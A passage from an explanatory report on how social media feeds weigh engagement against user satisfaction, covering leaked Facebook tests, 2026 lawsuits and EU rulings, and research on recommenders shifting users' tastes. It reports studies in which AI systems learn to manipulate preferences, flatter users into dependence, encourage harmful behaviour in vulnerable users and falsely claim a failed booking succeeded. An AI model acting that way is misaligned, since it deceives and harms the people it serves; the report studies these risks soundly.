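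Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a further system, which penalises repetitive notifications, cut the daily number again and raised the click rate. A higher click rate doesn't necessarily mean more clicks. If someone clicks on two notifications out of ten and Instagram drops five that they ignored, the rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

### Demoting posts that users call bad for the world

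In November 2020, Facebook staff posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", named for the predicted probability that users would rate a post "bad for the world". In the first experiment, Facebook demoted posts with a high predicted probability. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. In the staff summary that Roose and colleagues obtained, this drop was the only bad result and the team's reason for trying another approach.

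In the second experiment, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts, but each less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed than in the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and the company approved this version.

A rough calculation suggests why the second version lost less engagement. Suppose a post's score measures the engagement it will bring, and scores are evenly spread. Cutting a bad post's score by 10% moves it below posts that score up to 10% less, so each swap loses about 5% of a post's engagement on average. A 2% cut produces a fifth as many swaps, and each loses only about 1%, so the loss per demoted post is 25 times smaller. A firm that demotes five times as many posts by 2% therefore gets as many swaps as before with a fifth of the loss. But it can't keep the worst posts out this way, because a rumour with a very high score would still rank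 high after a 2% cut.

Facebook measured its loss in sessions, not total engagement, so the calculation explains only the direction of the result. Roose and colleagues don't report how much sessions fell or how long the tests ran. If the first test was short, its loss could have been the early part of a curve like the one for YouTube's tabloid videos.

That same month, Facebook also gave more weight to a secret score of news publishers' quality, to calm the feed after the US election. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen, who led the integrity division, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the paper's sources had no decision-making authority. His statement does not rule out time spent as one reason among several.

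### Costs that may not fade

Some losses in engagement last. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and time spent was down by 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended. According to Cunningham and colleagues, groups kept on chronological feeds long-term at other platforms never caught up either, and time spent was also lower in a three-month study in 2020. Chronological feeds don't use predictions of what each person will engage with, so people presumably find less that they want, however long they use the feed.

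The experiment that hid toxic posts is harder to classify. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured lower use over six weeks, about as long as the tabloid test would have taken to break even in the model above. The loss might have turned into a gain by the third month, or it might have persisted if the curiosity that toxic posts provoke was bringing people back.

Engagement recovered after platforms cut back on clickbait, misleading thumbnails, tabloid videos and unwanted notifications, all of which get a reaction first and disappoint people afterwards. People take a while to learn what to expect from an app, so a platform that stops disappointing them has to wait for them to notice. The same argument doesn't apply to a post that people enjoy and never regret but would rate as bad for the world because of its effect on others. Demoting that post may reduce sessions indefinitely.

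### What firms were willing to lose

Zuckerberg was willing to limit Facebook's reshare boost only if MSI did not fall materially. Facebook staff set a similar test in an undated internal plan. They proposed demoting posts that had passed through two or more reshares, and removing predicted downstream shares from the ranking of all content in what the company called at-risk countries. They included all content because the software for spotting political posts missed too many in those countries. Although the staff had already shown that both measures reduced misinformation, they would still judge the experiment on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

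Measuring growth in such a test is reasonable, since a feed can't protect people who have stopped using it. But requiring no material loss rules out every change that causes a lasting loss, however large the benefit. It usually rules out changes that cause a temporary loss too, because the two look the same in a launch test of a week or two.

For years, YouTube's explicit chief goal was to increase watch time. *Measure What Matters*, Doerr's book, includes a September 2011 email from Goodrow to the company's leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post about the book, describes the target that followed, a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. In mid-2015 a source told Business Insider that daily viewing had passed 500 million hours.

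In 2017, YouTube was already surveying users about satisfaction, but its chief goal was still viewing time. Company-wide measures guided how YouTube paid its staff and built its software, including the recommender. An engineer could add predicted survey answers to the ranking formula, but if people then watched less, the change would count against the team's own goal. Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was preparing a new measure called "quality watch time" but had not yet settled how it would work.

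### Evidence from courts and regulators in 2026

Lawsuits in the United States have made some of Meta's internal goals public. In them, thousands of individuals, school districts and governments accuse social media companies of deliberately making their apps addictive to children, which the companies deny. In Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer for one family questioned Zuckerberg about internal documents that set goals to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), the lawyer also presented a 2020 document reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

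In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on behalf of a larger coalition. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email, shown in court, that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". The title comes from an internal Meta study of long-term retention among children aged roughly 10 to 12. A lawyer for the states summarised its finding as the younger a child starts, the better. A firm can raise retention by recruiting people who find it harder to leave, as well as by making its product more worthwhile.

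The exhibits are good evidence about 2016 and 2020, but they don't establish what Meta's goals are now. The judge also didn't get to weigh them. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, report that Meta ended the trial by settling with 47 states and agreeing to add child-safety measures. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) puts the value of the August settlements, which covered nearly every state and territory, at up to $18 billion. In October Meta also settled with two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial.

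European regulators have intervened more in the ranking itself than American ones have. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. It has issued several sets of preliminary findings this year, all of which the companies dispute. In February, it preliminarily concluded that TikTok's endless scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). This state resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In July, the Commission issued similar findings against Meta and asked the company to make its algorithms less focused on generating engagement (Engadget, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked the protections the company had added for teenagers.

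The Commission's findings of November 2026 concern TikTok's main feed and the "rabbit holes" of similar videos it can lead people into. The Commission wants TikTok to "rely more on users' explicit preferences" and "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

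If the Commission confirms that demand, TikTok would have to accept a loss of viewing that it would probably never choose. The size of the loss is hard to guess, because no platform has published a test of removing viewing time alone. If the Commission extended the demand to other platforms, the effects would differ. YouTube's valued watch time is viewing time filtered by star ratings. Meta's survey model for Reels uses predictions of what people will do with a video, very likely including how long they will watch. TikTok's survey model, as its engineers described it in 2024, mainly uses general descriptions of the user, the video and the creator, so TikTok could probably keep it. The Commission will have to decide whether a model that learned from viewing time counts as using it "as an indicator".

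### Why published results look better than the truth

Platforms rarely launch changes that reduce retention, and they mostly write about changes they have launched. The published record is therefore a selected sample, even if every figure is reported honestly.

Suppose a firm tests 100 changes that all make its feed more satisfying. Their true effect on daily users averages a loss of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between changes. Each test has a random error of the same size, and the firm launches a change only if its test shows no loss. About 24 pass, with an average measured gain of 0.08%. Someone who reads only about those 24 would conclude that satisfying people raises retention. But their true average effect is about zero, because some passed by luck, and the true average for all 100 is still a loss of 0.1%.

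The real proportions are unknown, but some published results fit this pattern. Meta claimed better retention for every deployment of its Reels survey model, as one would expect if it didn't deploy versions that reduced retention. Firms can also publish the benefit of a change and leave out any loss of engagement. YouTube reported that demoting borderline videos in 2019 led to a 70% drop in US viewing of them through recommendations from channels people didn't subscribe to, but it gave no figure for total viewing. YouTube argues that such videos aren't especially engaging on average. If so, the loss in total viewing was small, but outsiders can't check that without the figure.

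Evidence that firms didn't choose to release is less favorable to these changes. The first "bad for the world" test became public through a leak. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues registered their toxicity experiment in advance and ran it through a browser extension, so no platform could decide whether to release the result. They found that engagement fell.

Leaks are also biased, because the staff who leak documents and the reporters who write about them look for conflicts between safety and growth. A test in which demoting bad posts didn't reduce engagement is less newsworthy. The average effect on engagement is probably somewhere between what the companies' papers and the newspapers report.

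The cases in which usage recovered are open to the same suspicion. Facebook's analysts ran the notification test for a year because they believed usage would recover, and they wrote about it because it did. They would have ended a similar test sooner, and published no post about it, if usage had stayed down. The group without quality rules is less suspect because Facebook kept it for two years regardless of the monthly figures, but outsiders know about it only from a leaked document and a book.

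Selection can also hide changes whose early engagement losses would have reversed. YouTube's tabloid demotion would have failed a two-week test, and similar changes presumably did fail one, so nobody learned how they would have affected engagement by the third month. Facebook's stronger demotion of "bad for the world" posts may have been one of them.

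## Why a satisfaction score can reward changing the user

Ratings can be misleading even when a change to a feed raises both ratings and usage. People answer a survey after they have watched a video, and usually after months of watching whatever the ranking chose for them, so their answers reflect the tastes they have by then. A ranking will earn high ratings if it finds videos that suit someone's tastes, but also if it gradually shifts those tastes towards videos the platform can easily supply.

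### Two topics over ten weeks

Suppose a platform can fill a slot in a user's feed with one of two topics, and the user rates the slot from 1 to 5 every week. Topic A always gets 3.6. Topic B gets 3.0 in the first week, and each week of exposure adds 0.3 until the rating reaches 4.5.

| Week | Rating of A | Rating of B | Total for A | Total for B | Total for B by original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
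| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 30.0 |

With a one-week goal, the platform should choose A. The totals tie at 18.0 after five weeks, and after ten weeks B leads by 40.5 to 36. But judged by the person's original tastes, B is worth 0.6 less than A every week.

Everyone in this example answers honestly, and a randomised experiment wouldn't expose the problem if ratings were its only outcome. In the tenth week, people who got B would rate it 4.5 and people who got A would rate it 3.6, so the team would report a 25% rise in satisfaction. Long holdouts protect a firm against clickbait, whose harms appear late, but here the extra weeks make B look better.

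The example works only if B's rating grows with exposure, and the psychological evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on how exposure changes liking. In one, people saw pictures of invented products, and each additional viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03. In other experiments liking wore off, as when people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments lasted minutes or days, so they are weak evidence about the effects of months of scrolling.

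If A's score fell by 0.1 points a week while B's kept growing, the totals would tie after four weeks instead of five. If both fell at that rate, A would stay ahead. Topics that become more satisfying with familiarity, such as a sport with complicated rules or a long feud between creators, seem most likely to behave like B.

### Estimating what tastes would have been

To find out how much of B's rating the feed created, a platform needs to know how the person's tastes would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced natural preference shifts, give a method for estimating this from records that platforms already have of the lists of items each person saw and the item they chose from each list.

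The researchers represent a person's tastes as a list of numbers $u$ and an item as another list $x$. The item's value to that person is the dot product $x\cdot u$. They assume people usually pick the more valuable items, with some randomness. The estimate then takes four steps.

1. A neural network reads someone's history and estimates their tastes at the next step. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so training uses the assumed choice rule to turn the estimate into a predicted choice, and compares that with what the person really chose.
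2. To test a new ranking before launch, the researchers let it propose a list, simulate the person's choice from that list and add the choice to the history.
3. They repeat this many times and average the results, which gives the tastes people would probably develop under the new ranking.
4. They run the same simulation with a recommender that shows items at random. The tastes that develop there are the natural preference shifts.

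Long-standing users are harder to simulate because the feed may already have shaped their tastes. For them, a second network uses their later choices to estimate what they liked at the start, and the simulation runs forward from that estimate.

The researchers then measure how far a ranking has moved someone:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chose at step $t$ under the ranking, $u_t$ is their tastes then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is a reference, either their original tastes or the ones they would have developed naturally. $D$ is large if people value what they get much more than they would have with the reference tastes. In the example, ten weeks of B give $D$ = 40.5 − 30 = 10.5 if the person's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, and ten weeks of A give zero.

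A random recommender only roughly approximates having no recommender. Ideally, the researchers would have used the tastes of somebody who can see all the content and choose freely, but no such person exists. A random feed also shows people things they would never have sought out, and they may come to like some of them.

### What happened to the simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because only simulation let them check estimated tastes against true ones. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. The users start with tastes around 130°. At each step they may shift their tastes towards whatever they expect the feed to keep offering, if they think that would be more rewarding. They also choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or, especially, 270°, which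 makes them easier for a recommender to satisfy.

An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to a user whose tastes are at 130°, and 1 to a user whose tastes have moved to 270°. With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise value over the whole run moved tastes in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed tastes in the same direction as the trained one, but less strongly.

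The paper calls the recommenders' reward "engagement", but the reward is the value of the chosen item according to the user's tastes at that moment. A survey would measure the same value if everybody answered it honestly and accurately. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By natural tastes |
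|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A platform that looked only at the first column would pick plain reinforcement learning, which scores 31% higher than the plain short-sighted recommender. But reinforcement learning's choices had a value of about zero when judged by the users' original tastes.

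The penalty adds the other two columns to the training goal, with equal weight. It kept users much closer to where they started, but it lowered the reinforcement learning system's score in the first column by 30%, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" the paper describes. The penalised systems have the highest totals across the three columns, but the researchers trained them to maximise that total. These results show that the penalty works as designed, but not whether users would be better off.

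The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, so the simulation can't show how often that happens on a real platform. Curmei and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if people in it end up consuming one type of content almost all the time. They also note that audits of real systems haven't found the strong extremism that theoretical models predict. The direction of the simulated effect is therefore more believable than its size.

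A real platform would have to rely on estimated tastes, and in the simulation these estimates made results look better than they were. For plain reinforcement learning, the learned model estimated the value, judged by users' natural tastes, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. The method might therefore help a platform choose between two rankings, but it couldn't show that either was harmless.

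### Rewards that the system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to any AI system that learns from people's evaluations. In its example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. The total turns positive at the third step, so a recommender that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations as he makes them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

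They prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will make the change. The example of A and B behaves in much the same way, and the system starts to choose B at a horizon of just over five weeks. A system that plans indefinitely but discounts the future would choose B if it counted each week as worth more than about 71% of the one before.

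Whether B is the better choice depends on whose tastes we use to judge it. The table applies five of the eight objectives that the paper compares to ten weeks of A or B. The fourth row assumes that the person's tastes would not have changed on their own.

| What judges the feed | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes in each week | 36 | 40.5 | B |
| Tastes at the end | 36 | 45 | B |
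| Tastes at the start | 36 | 30 | A |
| Tastes without the system | 36 | 30 | A |
| The first week alone | 3.6 | 3.0 | A |

Judging a recommender by users' original tastes can keep people from changing. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the recommender arrived, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he lost interest. This standard can also make people miserable. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that served his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often has to do nothing.

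*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how such influence can emerge in training. The researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't change. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking had failed, because users rated it before they could find out.

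The study involved no real users, and a chatbot can write whatever will please someone, whereas a feed can only choose from existing videos. But feeds personalise too, and an average rating hides changes in small groups of their users. If a ranking moved the tastes of 2% of its users by two points and left everyone else's unchanged, the average would change by 0.04 points.

### Regret that ratings can catch

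Surveys still have an advantage over watch time because people can use them to report regret. Suppose a third topic, C, holds people for longer every week while their rating of it falls from 3.6 to 2.5. A ranking based on watch time would choose C, while one based on ratings would drop it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* concludes from earlier research, including Google's, that survey answers match people's true preferences better than their behaviour does. But a survey measures the preferences people have when they answer. Ranking by ratings therefore removes the incentive to create habits people dislike having, but keeps the incentive to create tastes they are content with, like the taste for B.

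Costs can also fall outside the thing people rate. The best evidence comes from studies of flattering chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than others, although such answers can make people's judgment worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the flattering one, so a survey about the chatbot alone would have made it look like a success.

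A survey about a single video has the same limitation. Someone could give every clip five stars while finding books or films duller than before, and only a question about the rest of their life would detect that.

Later ratings catch some things that early ones miss. The month-long study *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people initially rated a chatbot that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it, but its appeal declined over the month. The researchers conclude that the short-term ratings typically used in training overstate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run. A platform that responded to the problem of B by using only first impressions would make this mistake instead.

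### Short-sighted rankings

Most of the survey prediction models described earlier predict how someone will rate the next video. A ranking that uses them isn't rewarded for changing people's tastes, whereas the recommenders at Google and Kuaishou that learn from later rewards can be. This makes manipulation that looks deliberate less likely, but the recommender in the simulation that optimized only for immediate rewards still changed its users' tastes.

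Accidents can start the process. In the example, a short-sighted ranking would show A in week one and never collect evidence that users come to like B as they see more of it. But if a tournament fills the feed with B for three weeks, B's rating reaches 3.9, higher than A's, so the ranking keeps showing B and its rating climbs to 4.5.

Firms can also reintroduce the long horizon without noticing. Engineers compare versions of a ranking using holdouts of six to twelve months, and the version that happens to show more of B will win on ratings. The firm has then selected for changing users, even though no part of the system planned to change them. Carroll and colleagues make the related point in the 2024 paper that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

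Shorter horizons also have drawbacks. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a system learns to avoid it only if it accounts for later rewards. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Changing the horizon therefore replaces one kind of bad influence with another, and which is worse depends on the platform.

### Changes people welcome

The numbers don't show whether B is bad for the person. If B is chess, a platform that showed only A would have deprived them of a hobby they now rate 4.5, but if B is betting tips, most people would see the same figures as a warning. The 2024 paper makes this point about Bob, noting that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Teaching and therapy are supposed to change people, and a rule that allowed only natural drift would prohibit much of that change.

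*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may change a person's preferences, instead of forbidding any change. It measures the change by comparing the person's preferences under the system with their preferences under a baseline and adding up the difference over time. The proposal allows for natural changes in preferences and is aimed at large or rapid shifts caused mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. The limit would slow harmful and welcome changes equally, so somebody still has to judge which is which. It also wouldn't prevent a small change in the wrong direction that affects hundreds of millions of people.

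### What a real test would measure

A platform could measure induced preference change by recording people's tastes when they join and again some months later, and comparing them with a randomly chosen group that gets a different feed. The table shows invented results for topics A and B, where both groups rated the same sample of videos each time.

| Topic and group | At entry | After six months | Change |
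|---|---|---|---|
| B, ranking under test | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| B, comparison group | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| A, ranking under test | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| A, comparison group | 3.6 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

The ranking caused a rise of 1.1 points for B and a fall of 0.3 for A. Without the comparison group, the platform would attribute B's whole 1.5-point rise to the ranking, including the 0.4 that would have happened anyway. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the later ratings alone would give the right average effect. The platform needs the entry ratings to value the feed by the tastes people arrived with and to find out who changed.

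The live tests from Google, Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou described earlier compare ratings, engagement or return visits between groups. None of their published results includes users' tastes at entry. The companies could estimate the difference $D$ with real users instead of a simulation by asking the comparison group to rate a random sample of the videos the ranking chose for the other group.

The survey has to show everyone the same videos, and they have to come from outside the feed, because viewing logs can mislead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how temporarily promoting one kind of content generates data that the recommender lacked because it had rarely shown that content. The feed then changes because the recommender has more data about the user. If people watch more cooking videos after a trial, they may have come to like cooking, or the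 recommender may have detected an interest they already had.

The survey should also hide whether the platform recommends a video, because a rating may partly reflect deference to a recommender that people have learned to trust. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after a cue suggesting that they would like or dislike them. They gave lower ratings after a "dislike" cue when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time. The system's accuracy made no such difference after "like" cues.

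*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The researchers asked them immediately, so the effect might have worn off. To check, they ran a month-long study with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A feed test could use a similar design and repeat the survey after a few weeks without the feed, to separate a lasting change of taste from a passing mood. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for this kind of data on language models, because current training methods consider only people's immediate preferences.

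We calculate that detecting an average shift of 0.1 points takes about 1,600 answers per group if answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. At a 2% response rate, the platform would have to show the survey to 80,000 people in each group. Detecting a two-point shift in only 2% of users takes about 10,000 answers per group. Measuring how individuals change requires surveying the same people twice. If answering once made nobody more likely to answer again, only one person in 2,500 would complete both surveys, and the platform would need about 4 million people per group to get 1,600 who did. A paid panel would be cheaper, though people who join panels may differ from other users.

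Comparing the feed with a random or chronological one would measure the effect of ranking as a whole, but people use such feeds less, so the groups would also differ in how much they watched and in who stayed. Comparing it with the same ranking without survey predictions would isolate the effect of the satisfaction signal, which is the effect that matters here, but that effect is probably small, so the test would need many more survey answers.

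The platform would still have to find out whether people welcome the change. Asking them afterwards has the original weakness, because Bob, once converted, would say he is glad. Asking people when they join what they would like to be interested in a year later gets an answer the feed hasn't yet influenced. The platform could then distinguish someone who wrote "chess" and got the change they wanted from someone who wrote "less gambling" and now loves betting tips.

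## What experiments show about feeds, satisfaction and attitudes

No platform has published a test of whether adding a satisfaction signal to its feed changes users' tastes or beliefs. The closest experiments measured what people saw, how satisfied they said they were, or how they felt about politics. A ranking change can remove bad posts from a feed without making anyone happier, or make people happier without changing what they believe.

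### What people see

The most direct evidence about exposure is a 15-day test in 2020, in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey. This cut views of misinformation by 12%, even though Facebook didn't ask anyone what was true. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the figure covers all misinformation or only political posts. Someone who would have seen 25 false posts during the test would have seen 22 instead. Seeing three fewer would probably change few minds, and the reported result doesn't cover beliefs.

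Facebook also used what it called "lightweight negative feedback", such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts a person would dislike, and it included those predictions in ranking. This signal is sparse, like survey answers, because people give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. According to documents from 2022, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% compared with a control group, ratings of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10% less common.

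These survey results are more convincing than those from Meta's later test on Reels, because Facebook trained the model on taps and judged it by survey answers. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long the negative-feedback test ran, and they report that people sometimes use such buttons to hurt accounts they oppose. A model trained on the buttons may reflect some of that behavior.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, looked more closely at what a feed based on stated preferences would contain. It covered 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants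 then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this]?" The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
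| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

People wanted the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked slightly more than the latest tweets, but they wanted its political picks less than the latest political tweets. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the algorithmic feed. The algorithm therefore had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter than on whether they wanted what it showed them.

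The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the most points. The tweets in this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less hostility between the two political sides.

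But almost all of the last two reductions came from removing tweets that leaned towards the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat's feed would lose Republican attacks on Democrats but keep Democratic attacks on Republicans. Compared with the algorithm's feed, the feed also made no significant difference to how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

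The researchers found a fairly simple way to avoid this. Users could choose from only three answers, so many tweets tied, and the original version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed had much less of it and no longer showed people more tweets from their own side. A platform that relies only on satisfaction would have no reason to do this, since users rated the tied tweets equally.

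The feed was hypothetical, and the researchers had few tweets to choose from. According to the 2023 preprint, the two original lists shared 2.35 tweets on average, which leaves fewer than 18 distinct ones. We calculate that ten tweets drawn at random from that pool would share between five and six with the algorithm's feed. With a bigger pool, the researchers might have found civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. They also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them, and those predictions are often weak.

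*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* suggests that people don't always choose one-sided feeds. The feeds that young adults curated themselves included about as much content from the other political side as the feed that maximised engagement, and their top items were more trustworthy. People may accept opposing views more readily in news articles than in tweets, but the studies also used different samples and pools of content, so comparing them can't settle the question.

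### How satisfied people say they are

Surveys that ask about a platform as a whole seldom detect the effect of a ranking change. At the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper, two platforms said they use such surveys, and participants agreed that most changes have effects too small for them to detect. Facebook's points system raised the share of people at the highest level of satisfaction by only half a percent. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

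Survey questions about specific experiences detect more effects than questions about general well-being, so it seems easier for a platform to show that it has reduced a particular bad experience than that it has made people's lives better. Instagram found in 2020 that people who had received recent product changes reported less severe bullying than a holdout group, though reported bullying was no less common. In another internal study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

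In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and used the interviews to generate feeds. Participants preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining 23%. People who have just described their ideal feed may be inclined to like whatever they get. As a partial check on this, another group specified their preferences through a structured form, and they were about evenly split, with 33% for their own feed and 28% for the baseline. Describing their preferences therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people prefer the resulting feed. The comparison doesn't show whether people would still prefer the interview feed after using it for several months.

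### Four field experiments on political attitudes

Researchers have measured attitudes mostly through affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing political party. People rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100, and the measure is the gap between the two ratings. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

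Researchers ran the later experiments without the platforms' cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of consenting participants. The extension moved posts up or down if they expressed any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or hostility towards the other party. The experiment lasted seven to ten days.

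*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X. The analysis covered 9,386 people, who either kept their ordinary feeds or got one of five alternatives between September 2024 and February 2025. One alternative moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that a language model predicted average members of both parties would value. The last added articles from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political views.

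In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the ranked and chronological feeds that X already offered, without changing any posts. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

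| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | No detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile partisan posts moved down | Gap between parties 2.1 points smaller |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, averaged | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no significant effect on polarisation |
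| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | No significant effect |

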